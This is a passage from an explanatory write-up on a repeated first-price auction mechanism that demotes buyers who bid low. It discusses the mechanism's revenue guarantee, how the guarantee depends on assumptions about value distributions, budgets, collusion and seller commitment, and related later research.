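The theorem guarantees a fixed share of the benchmark for any number or mix of buyers and any distribution with a finite average. A one-shot auction cannot match this guarantee with sophisticated buyers, because its revenue can be an arbitrarily small share of the welfare when values vary widely. But the theorem does not show that the mechanism earns more than a one-shot auction in any particular market.

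Actual revenue may be far higher than the bound, especially from naive buyers. In the even-values example, the myopic buyer pays an average of 0.037 a round, over 300 times what the theorem guarantees from her. Competition could also push bids above the reserve, but the proof counts only revenue at the reserve price.

However, resting limits how much higher revenue can go. Since m buyers can win only about H items each in 2mH/(1 − δ) auctions, at most about half of the items sell, and only about a quarter when δ is 0.5. In the even-values example, the mechanism could not reach the Myerson revenue of 0.53 for any ε, even if every winner bid 1. A seller could let buyers win more items before they rest, but the theorem would not cover that change.

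### Where the assumptions matter

The seller must know the distribution of buyers' values, including its upper tail, and every buyer must have the same distribution. With a reserve of 0.417, a buyer whose values never exceed 0.4 could never gain from a purchase, so she would leave the good state however far ahead she looked. Advertisers' value distributions differ at least this much in a real market.

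Values must also be independent across buyers and rounds. If demand falls for a week, many items go unsold even if nobody is trying to manipulate the seller, and she may demote buyers who would have been good customers later.

Because demotion is permanent, such mistakes have lasting consequences. Agrawal and colleagues suggest treating each day as a separate game and returning everyone to the good state overnight. But the threat of demotion weakens as the reset approaches. With ten buyers and ε = 0.5, the proof requires buyers to care about the next 17,800 rounds, so it could not cover a market that resets every thousand auctions.

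The model also omits budgets. A buyer who runs out of money after the unsold count reaches its limit cannot bid the reserve, and the seller demotes her as if she had chosen to bid low.

The analysis also assumes that each buyer acts in her own interest, and collusion would break that assumption. Suppose three sophisticated buyers with values between 0 and 1 agree that two of them will let the seller demote them. The third then buys for whichever of them values the item most. With only one buyer in the good state, the reserve drops from 0.417 to 0.25 while the share of items the group can buy stays the same, so the seller's revenue falls by 40%. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) offers a collusion-proof way to allocate a single good repeatedly, but it aims to maximise the players' total utility, not the seller's revenue.

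Finally, the seller must commit to her rule. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025) point out in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* that revenue unsurprisingly rises with the number of sophisticated buyers when the seller can commit and buyers draw new values each round. They instead study a seller who cannot commit and a single buyer with a fixed value. In a two-round game with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller does best to target naive buyers with a falling price if the chance that the buyer is sophisticated is below about 63%. Above that, she targets sophisticated buyers with a rising price and earns less.

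When nearly all buyers are sophisticated, adding a few naive ones lowers revenue further. A sophisticated buyer who refuses an offer can now pass for a naive buyer with a low value, so refusing becomes more tempting. But in an endless game, adding naive buyers eliminates an equilibrium from earlier models with only sophisticated buyers, in which the seller has to give the item away. Patel and colleagues find other plausible equilibria in which the seller earns a constant share of what she could earn with commitment, as long as the discount factor is not too close to one.

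### Later work

The mechanism appeared as a one-page conference abstract, *Robust Repeated First Price Auctions* (2021), which refers readers to the 2019 paper for details. As of December 2026, no published work appears to improve the mechanism's constants, relax its main assumptions, or test it on auction data. No exchange is known to have used it, although one could run something similar without announcing it.

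The closest evidence from advertising data is still Mirrokni and colleagues' test of a bank-account auction. Buyers' relative regret was below 0.2%, which suggests they would have had little reason to bid differently. But that auction used second-price rules and had no permanent demotion, so its success is not evidence that buyers would stay in the good state here.
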